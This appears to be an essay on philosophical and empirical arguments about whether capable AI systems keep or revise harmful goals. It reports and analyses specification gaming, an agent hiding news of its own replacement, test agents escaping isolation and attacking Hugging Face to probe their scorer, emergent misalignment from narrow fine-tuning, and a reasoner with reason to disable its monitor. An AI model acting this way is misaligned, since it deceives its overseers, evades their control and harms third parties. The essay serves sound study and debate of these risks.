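|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Ask the technicians to wait | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.495 |
| Rent more computers | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
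| Bribe the opponent | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The last row assumes that the opponent has a 75% chance of accepting the bribe and losing on purpose. Otherwise she reports it, and the organisers award her the match. The agent offers the bribe. If her chance of accepting were only 60%, the last row would fall to 0.48 and the agent would rent computers instead. The agent has no view about honesty in either case. Its options now include actions on the machine and on the opponent as well as legal moves, but the utilities are 1 and 0 in every row.

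The table doesn't show how the agent would come up with the rows, which is the hard part. An agent with an email account could do an enormous number of things, and almost none of them would affect the match. Finding the few that would is the frame problem again. Perhaps a machine could get by with rough rules about what to consider, since human strategists miss things too. Fodor replied that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how anyone, human or machine, correctly separates what is relevant from what isn't.

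Müller and Cannon are therefore entitled to ask for an explanation. But they don't show that a machine that can widen its frame can also reflect on its goals. Finding what is relevant to a goal is a different ability from judging the goal. A critic could try to fill this gap by arguing that no system can pick out what is relevant in an open-ended world unless it can also reconsider its ultimate goals, but the examples of the general and the chess-playing adult don't establish that.

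### AIXI, an agent with no frame to leave

AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, is an extreme case because its world model leaves out nothing that a computer could simulate. As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it, AIXI forecasts by taking a weighted sum over environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$$

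- $\xi$ (xi) is AIXI's overall forecast.
- $e_{1:t}$ is everything AIXI receives up to time $t$. Each item is an observation together with a reward.
- $a_{1:t}$ is the list of actions that AIXI takes up to time $t$.
- $\nu$ (nu) is one possible environment, and $\nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$ is the probability it gives to those observations and rewards if AIXI takes those actions.
- $w_{\nu}$ is the weight that AIXI gives to that environment before it has any experience. The full set of weights is its prior.

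AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, counting later rewards for less. Each new observation shifts weight towards the environments in which it was more likely.

An agent such as AIXI could "discover" its off switch through ordinary learning from evidence, with no change in its interest in reward. In a simplified example, AIXI considers only two environments. One contains nothing but a Go board, and the other contains the board in a room with an unreliable power supply. AIXI starts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and then the screen goes blank for a moment. The probability of this was 0.01 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.009 and 0.05, so the second environment now has 0.05/0.059, or about 85%, of the total weight.

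In the online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one reader took the paper to claim that no agent with a broad view of the world could keep a narrow goal, because thinking about the goal would destabilise it. The reader offered AIXItl as a straightforward counterexample, since it would have a very broad view and a perfectly stable goal. AIXItl is a variant of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) explains that AIXItl limits the length of an environment's description and the computing time for each step.

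Another participant replied that AIXI can't show that goals survive reflection, because it can't reason about its goals at all. Müller and Cannon had made much the same point in their paper. The reply succeeds against the claim that a mind could examine its goal and still keep it. But if AIXI considers every computable environment and still cannot reflect on its goals, then a wide frame does not logically entail goal reflection.

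It is less clear how much this shows about machines that people could build. A third reader thought that the paper's claim was about what tends to happen, and that a single exotic counterexample does little against such a claim. AIXI is also an extremely exotic agent. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it isn't even "limit computable", meaning that no program could start with a guess at AIXI's next action and keep improving it until it settled on the right answer. They do construct a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward, but it could take an extremely long time to settle on an action. AIXI avoids the frame problem by using an impossible amount of computation to consider every possibility, so it never has to decide which ones to look at.

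AIXI's good behaviour also depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that ties AIXI to almost any fixed routine. This prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the routine but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. Suppose this environment has a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91, and the routine yields 0.3 of the maximum reward. If AIXI deviates, it can expect at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, so it sticks to the routine. Following the routine never gives AIXI evidence against this environment, because the environment matches the normal forecast until AIXI deviates.

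In one of their cases, AIXI has to predict a sequence of ones and zeros. It keeps following the routine even though the routine gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops AIXItl, the reader's counterexample, from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but add that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. For the AlphaGo question, their result means that an agent can model the whole world and still never act outside a narrow routine. If the routine were "make only legal Go moves", a dogmatic AIXI might keep making them even when it could see its off switch. It lacks exploration rather than the ability to reflect on its goals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding an exploration method can reduce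 the problem. But one exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Real systems outside their frames

Today's AI agents choose their actions with language models, which have learned about far more than any one task. Researchers can test whether these agents act outside the bounds that people intended. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to beat a strong chess engine. Some of the models tried to win in ways the experimenters hadn't intended. The result resembles a small part of Omohundro's story, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) points out that it came from a single toy setting.

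Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings to study "specification gaming", in which a model scores well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the model can pass an automatic check by inventing a summary. In another, an AI email assistant tells the user which emails to read. One email recommends replacing the assistant with a better one, and they measure whether the assistant hides it more often than an email about replacing some other tool. Every frontier model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Giving models a way to back out, or telling them not to exploit the flaw, reduced the gaming but didn't end it.

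The study also compared four pairs of models before and after training in reasoning by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Gaming rose by between 32% and 170% in relative terms, so a 32% rise would take a rate of 10% to 13.2%. The trained models may be better at working out what will score well, or training may have rewarded similar tricks and made them habitual. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and only the first would be means-ends reasoning about a new situation. Some of the settings also make the opportunity explicit. In one, the prompt states which wrong answer will earn the most points, so the setting tests whether a model will take a shortcut but not whether it can find one.

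A much larger case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did so for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

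Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work, so stealing the answers seems not to have been its main purpose. The intended frame contained a piece of software to test. The agents' frame came to include the scorer, the other agents and an outside company, because each had some bearing on the score. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway, so in their case a wider view of the situation did not bring restraint.

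They are not clear examples of a means-ends agent, though. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent whose fixed goal was to pass its own test would do that only if it had little to lose, and some of them did think they had already ruined their chances of passing. But Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning as "We should obey collective", which sounds more like loyalty to a group. If some of these agents did adopt a new goal, they were still not harmless.

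The account of the agents' motives is tentative. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI models, including one that had taken part in the incident, to read most of the material. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk said the agents' own reasoning often swayed this analysis. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to establish whether developers can trace such behaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it.

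One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is an impression, but the agents did keep up a joint effort for days, and one of them gave others hundreds of assignments. Their strategy was much less impressive. Within hours they found a simple way to cheat, but they rejected it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, and the simple cheat would have worked. Much of the agents' later work, including the attack, was an attempt to get around a check that didn't exist, and the activity died down after many of their runs ended. A plan to take over the world would have to last much longer while people actively tried to stop it, and it would fail if the agents made many mistakes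 of that kind.

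## Would a system able to take over also question its own goals?

To take over the world, a system would need to understand people in detail, including what they value and what they would resist. Müller and Cannon think that a machine that understood this much could also question its own goal, and might well give it up. If so, the powerful means-ends agent in the repaired argument would be unlikely to stay dangerous, even if it were very good at looking beyond its task.

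### Thoughts for a Go player

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with two lists of thoughts that AlphaGo+++, their imaginary Go program, might have. Under the usual argument for AI risk, the program could think about robbing a bank, its off switch and world domination, and could also conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances of winning.

The same picture seems to put ten other thoughts out of its reach:

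- Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- It is responsible for its actions.
- Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, which may cause suffering and violate their rights.
- Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Stabbing the human would hurt her, so it should avoid doing so, other things being equal.
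- Some things are more important than its winning at Go.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some goals are better than others.
- The most overall utility is better than the least.

Müller and Cannon think it arbitrary that a program clever enough to plan a bank robbery should be unable to think about promises and rights.

A means-ends agent could have several of the ten. It would know that stabbing people hurts them, because it would need to predict how they would react. It would also have a reason to prefer consistent goals, since inconsistent ones would make it waste effort undoing its own work. But it seems to lack any reason to conclude that it shouldn't stab anyone or that it should care less about Go, and the dispute is about judgments like these, which count against the agent's goal.

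### Four possible explanations

Müller and Cannon consider four possible explanations for why a superintelligent machine would keep a harmful goal: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the revision. They object that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them, and act accordingly. This shows that a mind can do all three, but not that every highly capable mind will.

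Häggström answers each case separately:

- It can't reflect: Häggström rules this out. A superintelligence by definition has every cognitive ability that humans have, and people can reflect on their goals.
- It doesn't reflect: He leaves this open where final goals are concerned. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, and "extrapolating wildly" from this suggests that a superintelligence would do so even more. He adds that the answer may depend on how engineers design the machine.
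- It never revises its goals: He thinks this is close to the truth. He expects revisions only in special situations, such as when another agent makes a threat.
- It doesn't act on the revision: He rules this out too, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. If it never acts on a "new goal", it hasn't really adopted one.

The last answer is too hasty, since people often resolve to change and then carry on as before. But this flaw doesn't weaken the argument about risk, because a machine that sincerely regretted its goal and still pursued it would be just as dangerous as one with no regrets.

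Häggström therefore grants the critics that the machine he describes can question its final goal and may sometimes do so. His case depends almost entirely on the claim that the machine would keep the goal after questioning it.

### Considering a claim and accepting it

Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon's lists conflate two meanings of "accessible". A claim is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether the claim is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. All ten of the supposedly forbidden thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because humans can consider them and a superintelligence can consider anything that humans can.

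Strong accessibility is different because intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs. In Häggström's example, the more intelligent an agent is, the harder it should be for it to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If a superintelligent Go player doesn't accept that killing all humans has negative utility, the reason may be that the claim is false by its standards. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing everyone has zero utility if it leaves the number of wins unchanged.

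Häggström acknowledges that Müller and Cannon surely didn't mean "bad for winning at Go" by "negative utility". He therefore tries two meanings that don't depend on the machine's goal: more violations of the Ten Commandments, and less pleasure minus suffering in the world. A superintelligent Go player could work out that killing everyone would have either effect and still go on with its plan.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral knowledge. A superintelligence might know better than anyone what it ought to do without caring about doing it.

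Müller and Cannon foresee a reply of this kind. They ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, whether a superintelligent AI could lack motivation altogether, and whether such an AI would threaten anyone. But a machine unmoved by ethics could still be strongly motivated to win at Go. Only the first question creates a problem for Dung, and its answer depends on what moral judgments are.

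### Judging a new goal by the old one

To decide whether to change its goal, an agent needs a standard for comparing the old goal with the new one. Until it has made the change, the only standard it has is the old goal. Let $U_1$ be the agent's present utility function and $U_2$ the one that it is considering. The agent switches only if

$$E[U_1 \mid \text{switch to } U_2] > E[U_1 \mid \text{keep } U_1]$$

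where $E$ is the expected value. Both sides use $U_1$. Suppose a paperclip maker expects to produce a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, and 2,000 if it switches to preserving ecosystems. It compares 2,000 with a million and keeps its goal. The switch might be wonderful for ecosystems, but that benefit doesn't appear in the inequality.

In a short summary of his paper, Dung gives the example of wanting his football team to win. If he stopped wanting this, it would be bad for that goal, because he might then join the other side. This is why Bostrom includes keeping their final goals unchanged among the things that very different agents would seek.

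Under the same rule, an agent should change its goal when doing so serves the goal it already has. One example is the paperclip maker that gave in to a stronger machine's ultimatum. Häggström notes that the example holds under the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, but apparently not under functional decision theory. That theory is newer and more controversial, and was developed partly to describe agents that blackmail doesn't work on.

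*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* gives three conditions that cover most cases in which an agent would change its own goal. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its goal. For example, an AI might change its goal to make a promise believable. If it offers to reward Alice for cooperating but will have no reason to do so afterwards, Alice will foresee this and refuse.

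Changing its goal can help the AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the AI can make 30 paperclips without Alice's wire and 100 with it, and that giving Alice the promised reward would leave it with 80. A pure paperclip maximiser would keep all 100, so Alice gives it no wire and it makes 30. Now suppose the AI visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips. Once it has the wire, it scores 80 if it keeps its promise and 100 − 50 = 50 if it cheats. Alice can see that it will keep its promise, so she supplies the wire. The AI ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 30, so the change was worthwhile by its original goal.

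This offers humans some hope. In a story that opens the same paper, a paperclip maker fears that its programmers will switch it off, so it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips, the programmers, and the flourishing of humanity. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

The machine would have made more paperclips by faking its change of goal, so the story works only if people can tell a real change from a fake one. The paper also says that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably not change its goal at all, because it would have little need for anyone's trust. A system close to a decisive strategic advantage would be in much the same position. Even in the story, the machine changes its goal to gain an advantage, not because it concludes that making paperclips is a poor goal.

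### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. The real goal must have been something like "maximise paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch".

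He later concedes that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. The inequality has the same weakness. It shows that an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal will also judge a change of goal that way, but not that a very capable machine would be such an agent.

Human beings don't seem to have stable goals. People get bored, make friends and read books, and any of these can give them a new aim that doesn't serve the old one. Häggström suggests that such flexibility is a symptom of confusion, since people don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any. He may be right, but then a machine whose goals came from a messy training process might be similarly confused. The argument that a capable system would keep its goals is strongest for a machine with one clearly specified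 goal and weaker for today's language models, whose goals nobody has written down.

The first of Dung's two replies to the point about humans is that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers fit this view because they still want food and refuse it for the sake of something else. But if loyalty, curiosity and justice aren't final goals, they must all somehow serve drives like hunger, which is hard to believe.

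Dung's other reply is that humans and machines may differ. With reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to do well by almost any reward function (the formula that scores its behaviour), even a pointless one. He mentions video-game systems that found ways to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game properly, and whose skill didn't lead them to a more sensible aim.

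This is evidence that skill and goals can vary independently, but it comes from narrow systems, like the chess and Go programs that Müller and Cannon cite on the other side. Dung leaves open whether just any reward function could give a system the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only certain kinds of reward can, then having that ability would somewhat limit which goals a system could have.

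*General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the orthogonality thesis, argues that if nearly all superintelligent machines ended up with the same few goals, designers who wanted a different goal would fail. They would fail even if they knew about the effect, did everything they could to prevent it, and had a million years of well-funded research. The essay considers this very unlikely, and repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

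The essay also describes a design that would let a machine reflect without letting reflection control what it does. One part is a capable reasoner whose main goal is to continue existing. The other is a simple monitor that measures progress towards a set goal and punishes or erases the reasoner if progress stops. The reasoner could therefore decide that its task was worthless and still do it well. An employee who writes a press release she disagrees with is in a milder version of this position.

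This avoids the circularity, because the reasoner doesn't have to accept the set goal as its own. But a clever reasoner would have a strong motive to disable the monitor, so the design might not last long. The essay is also about what determined designers could build, so it gives little idea of what ordinary designers are likely to build by accident.

### What would rescue the critics

The critics need a kind of moral truth that could change a machine's mind whatever it already wanted. Häggström identifies three claims that would together provide it:

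- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
- Knowable moral truth: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what these truths are. Häggström calls this moral cognitivism.
- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what morality requires will act accordingly.

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of three claims: moral truths exist, they can be known, and knowing them would motivate the machine to act on them. All three are necessary. If there are no moral truths, the machine has nothing to discover, and if nobody can know them, it won't find them. If it finds them but they don't motivate it, it can disregard them as easily as the Ten Commandments. Häggström admits that if all three claims are true, most of his case for goal stability fails, but he is sceptical that they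 are.

Häggström thinks moral realism is implicit throughout Müller and Cannon's paper, though they don't explicitly endorse it. Müller and Cannon argue that their opponents could escape their argument by holding that no goal is better than any other, but that these opponents have neither stated nor defended that view. They add that anyone who held it could not discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls that a straw man, since he doubts moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day.

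Dung reports how popular two of the three claims are among metaethicists, philosophers who study what moral judgments are and whether they can be true. The figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers and include those who only lean towards a view.

| Question | For | Against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

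The survey didn't ask about scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, but Dung says it plays only a minor role in current debates. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would accept both (0.6535 × 0.4118). The true share is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism. A poll can't settle the question, but this one shows that the critics' rescue depends on a combination of views that most specialists probably don't hold.

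Many internalists accept only a weaker version of internalism, on which moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Even if a moral judgment does motivate the machine, a stronger motive may outweigh it.

Dung argues that strong internalism wouldn't help either. It holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must be motivated to do it. The usual objection is the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well and doesn't care about it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and feel no pull to follow it, but they deny that such a professor is making genuine moral judgments. He may be using the word "ought" to report what other people call obligatory.

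According to strong internalism, a machine that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone would not have made a sincere moral judgment. "This is not comforting", Dung remarks. His point is that internalism only defines what counts as a moral judgment, so it would not stop the machine from killing.

A critic could answer that if genuine moral judgment is a cognitive achievement, a machine without it isn't superior to humans in every domain and so isn't a full superintelligence. That may be correct by definition. But the objection bears on a takeover only if moral judgment matters for gaining power, and it is hard to see why it would if the machine could still predict what people will judge to be wrong.

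### Could ability and values grow together?

Critics could argue that the process that makes a machine brilliant would usually give it decent goals as well. They don't have to show that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is impossible. Dung attributes such a hypothesis to the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggested in 2020 that moral and non-moral learning depend on each other, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, sensitivity to ethically relevant features of a situation could be built deep into any system with high general intelligence, and "not easily removed" without damaging its other abilities.

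Dung replies that Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. He grants that the hypothesis would still weaken the case for existential risk if it made decent goals very likely. His main answer is again that being good at moral reasoning is different from having moral goals. Railton describes the ability as being "appropriately responsive" to ethical features, which could mean either. A nurse and a con artist may both notice that an old man is lonely, but only the nurse treats his loneliness as a reason to be kind. Railton's hypothesis helps the critics only if a system can't learn to notice such things without also coming to care about them.

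Dung's summary also discusses an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. Their intelligence may have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism, but some of them, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish and had urgent reasons of their own to oppose it. All of them were human, so the example is weak evidence about minds with a very different origin.

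*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, goes further than Railton. It argues that the values built into evolved minds also get them past the frame problem, by directing their attention. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, a game could unfold in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. According to the paper, a machine that judged everything by a single utility function would be overwhelmed in the open world, and so could never carry out the paperclip plan.

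A chess program is a strange example for this purpose. It copes with the many possible moves by learning which positions tend to lead to a win, then looking closely at the promising ones. This gives it something like values, but they are instrumental ones that serve a single fixed goal. The paper is right that an agent needs a way to filter what it considers, but it doesn't show that the filter has to contain anything like kindness or fairness.

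The paper argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn from human writing and most published writing condemns murder and theft. According to the paper, a model asked how to maximise paperclip production will suggest machinery and materials, and the probability that it would propose human flesh as a raw material is zero, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

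Much of this is plausible as a description of what language models do by default. But a model that learns from human writing also learns what villains say, and developers keep training it afterward. Researchers can test whether the decent values last through that further training.

### Changing a model's values by training

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, as the researchers expected.

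The model gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which Betley and colleagues had not expected. On a selected set of these questions, it did so 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, violent or illegal advice, and praise for Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

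To find the cause, the researchers ran three comparisons. They trained one group of models on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. Since the third group trained on the same code, insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The researchers hypothesize that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, and that a model that learns to slip flaws into a trusting user's program seems to learn something broader about how to treat people.

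Betley and colleagues also produced the effect without code, using number sequences that often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They report that another team produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%.

These results count against the idea that values learned from human writing are hard to remove. GPT-4o's training data contained an enormous amount of moral condemnation, yet 6,000 examples were enough to make it recommend hiring a hitman. The effect was almost absent in less capable models but reached about 50% in the more recent GPT-4.1, which is the opposite of what one would expect if intelligence protected good values.

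It is less clear whether the models kept their abilities. Rates of insecure code and misaligned answers don't measure general ability, and a model that gave misaligned answers might also have become worse at mathematics or planning. Betley and colleagues mention one study in which training on incorrect answers written by humans caused broad misalignment, but the misaligned answers also tended to be incoherent. In that case, bad values and lost ability seem to have occurred together, as Railton's hypothesis would predict.

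Another of their findings gives more support to orthogonality. Researchers can train a model to be misaligned only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the user's message. The model has the same stored knowledge whether it behaves well or badly. Comparing its scores on the same ability tests with and without the trigger would be a good way to find out how much a model's values can change without affecting its abilities.

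The experiments also partly support the critics. Narrow training on code changed how the models talked about marriage, politics and the future of humanity, so their values don't seem to be a separate part that engineers can swap without affecting the rest, unlike the utility function in Bostrom's picture. The researchers also described the misbehaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". A model that praises dictators in one answer and recommends an overdose in the next isn't pursuing a final goal with great skill. The experiments tested how models behave after training, which leaves open whether a much more capable system would reject its new values after thinking them over.

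### Reflection with a bad ending

Even a machine that revised its goals to fit moral truth might not spare humanity. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter morally, were objectively true. A machine that acted on this view would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient by this measure, so the machine would replace them. Bostrom suggests a compromise if people could still choose the machine's values: it would convert almost the whole accessible universe but leave the Milky Way to us.

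The critics' argument therefore needs a fourth claim, that the true morality favours keeping humans alive. Suppose someone gives realism a 70% chance, knowable moral truth 70% if realism is true, and internalism 70% if both are true. If all three hold, they give the fourth claim an 80% chance. The chance that moral truth would save humanity is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 27%. These numbers are invented, and fairly generous by the standards of the PhilPapers survey. Häggström similarly concludes that the possibility that all three claims are true lowers the risk, but not to zero.

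If there is no moral truth to find, machines that reflect on their goals could end up with many different ones. Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine revises it. Under the full Tall Order, every machine's goal would end up at the same point, while under the orthogonality thesis it could end up at almost any point. There might also be a moderate number of possible endpoints, some good for humans and some terrible, and a machine's starting goal would then determine which one it reached.

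The paper on self-modifying AI gives an example of how badly a series of goal changes can turn out. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance. To make it binding, each rewrites its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger machine whose goal is to have more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. They agree because peace would allow so many more thumbtacks. The former paperclip maker now wants a universe without paperclips, even though it made both changes voluntarily and for good reasons by the standards it had at the time.

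## What must be added to prediction before a system can pursue ends?

A predictor has no goal, unlike the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker, which had goals from the start, even if those goals later changed in strange ways. What must be added to turn a predictor into a means-ends agent depends on what it already calculates.

### What a predictor computes

A predictor takes some evidence $e$ and gives each possible outcome $o$ a probability, $P(o \mid e)$. If exactly one of the outcomes must happen, the probabilities add up to 1. Engineers train the predictor by scoring its forecasts against what happened and adjusting it to score better.

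The scoring method affects whether a system learns to report accurate probabilities, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent proponents of the case for AI risk, explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The obvious method, rewarding a system with the probability it gave to what actually happened, would teach it to exaggerate. If the chance of rain is 80%, a system that reports 80% earns 0.8 on rainy days and 0.2 on dry ones, or 0.68 on average, while a system that reports 100% earns 0.8 on average.

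Log loss avoids the problem. It is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{what happened} \mid e)$$

If the chance of rain is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an average loss of 0.50, a forecast of 50% averages 0.69, and one of 99% averages 0.93. A forecast of 100% has an infinite loss on the first dry day. The system therefore does best by reporting its true estimate. Logarithms also let developers score a language model on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and add up the scores to get its score for the whole text.

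Log loss depends on the probability a system assigned to what happened, not on whether the outcome was good. A system that gave a flood a 30% chance incurs a loss of 1.2 if the flood comes, the same as if it had given a sunny day a 30% chance and the sun came out. A predictor can forecast that people would hate a flood, but that forecast gives it no reason to prevent one.

### One set of forecasts, two choices

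Suppose a storm is two days away from the reservoir above the town, which leaves time to release water safely. A predictor gives the probabilities of the outcomes under three gate settings, and two machines use them. One machine's goal is to keep water, so it assigns a utility of 1 to a full reservoir and 0.5 to a half-full one, whether or not the town floods. The other's goal is to protect the town, so it assigns 1 to a dry town and 0 to a flooded one. The last two columns show each machine's expected utility.

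| Gates | Full reservoir, dry town | Half-full reservoir, dry town | Full reservoir, flooded town | Keep water | Protect town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | **1.00** | 0.70 |
| Half open | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.90 |
| Fully open | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.53 | **0.99** |

The first machine shuts the gates and the second opens them fully. Their probabilities are identical, so better forecasting wouldn't make them choose the same action. Before the predictor can make either choice, someone has to add a ranking of outcomes and a rule for acting on that ranking.

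### The cost of planning

Three gate settings are easy to compare, but most plans have several steps. With ten options at each of six steps, there are a million possible plans. If each forecast took a thousandth of a second, a machine could check them all in about 17 minutes, but with twelve steps it would need about 32 years. More accurate forecasts would not reduce the number of plans to check.

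Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sketched a planner that forecasts the outcome of every possible action and reports the best one. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky objects that even a route planner can't work this way. He would start with a method such as A* search, which adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left and extends the routes with the lowest total first. Similarly, anyone can work out exactly where a given series of turns will leave a Rubik's Cube, but by his account researchers took about thirty years to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. The hard part was finding the right turns to forecast.

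*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) tests planning and prediction separately in a small language model that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model solved 36.3% of puzzles at the first attempt when it wrote out both a plan and a prediction of what its next move would do. It solved 28.9% without the plan and 25.6% without the prediction. Neither skill fully made up for the absence of the other, though the experiment covered only one model and one type of puzzle.

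### What would happen if one acted

The gate table also relies on forecasts of what would happen if the agent opened the gates, which can differ from what usually happens when the gates are open. Suppose the reservoir's records cover 200 nights, and operators usually opened the gates when they expected a storm.

| | Gates open | Gates shut |
|---|---|---|
| Stormy nights | 90 nights, 18 floods | 10 nights, 5 floods |
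| Calm nights | 10 nights, no floods | 90 nights, no floods |
| All nights | 100 nights, 18 floods | 100 nights, 5 floods |

A predictor that sees only the gate setting should forecast an 18% chance of flooding when the gates are open and 5% when they are shut. Those forecasts are accurate as long as the operators keep their habits. But an agent that shut the gates to get the lower figure would make matters worse, because on stormy nights the town flooded 20% of the time with the gates open and 50% with them shut. If half of all nights are stormy, always opening the gates gives a 10% chance of flooding and always shutting them gives 25%. Statisticians mark the difference with the word "do":

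$$P(\text{flood} \mid \text{open}) = 0.18 \qquad P(\text{flood} \mid do(\text{open})) = 0.10$$

Here the agent could solve the problem by looking at the weather. In general, it has to know which factors influence both the action and the outcome, which is causal knowledge. One good way to get this knowledge is to set the gates at random and watch what happens, but a system that does this is already acting on the world. A system that only predicts has to get its causal knowledge from experiments that people have recorded or from what they have written about causes.

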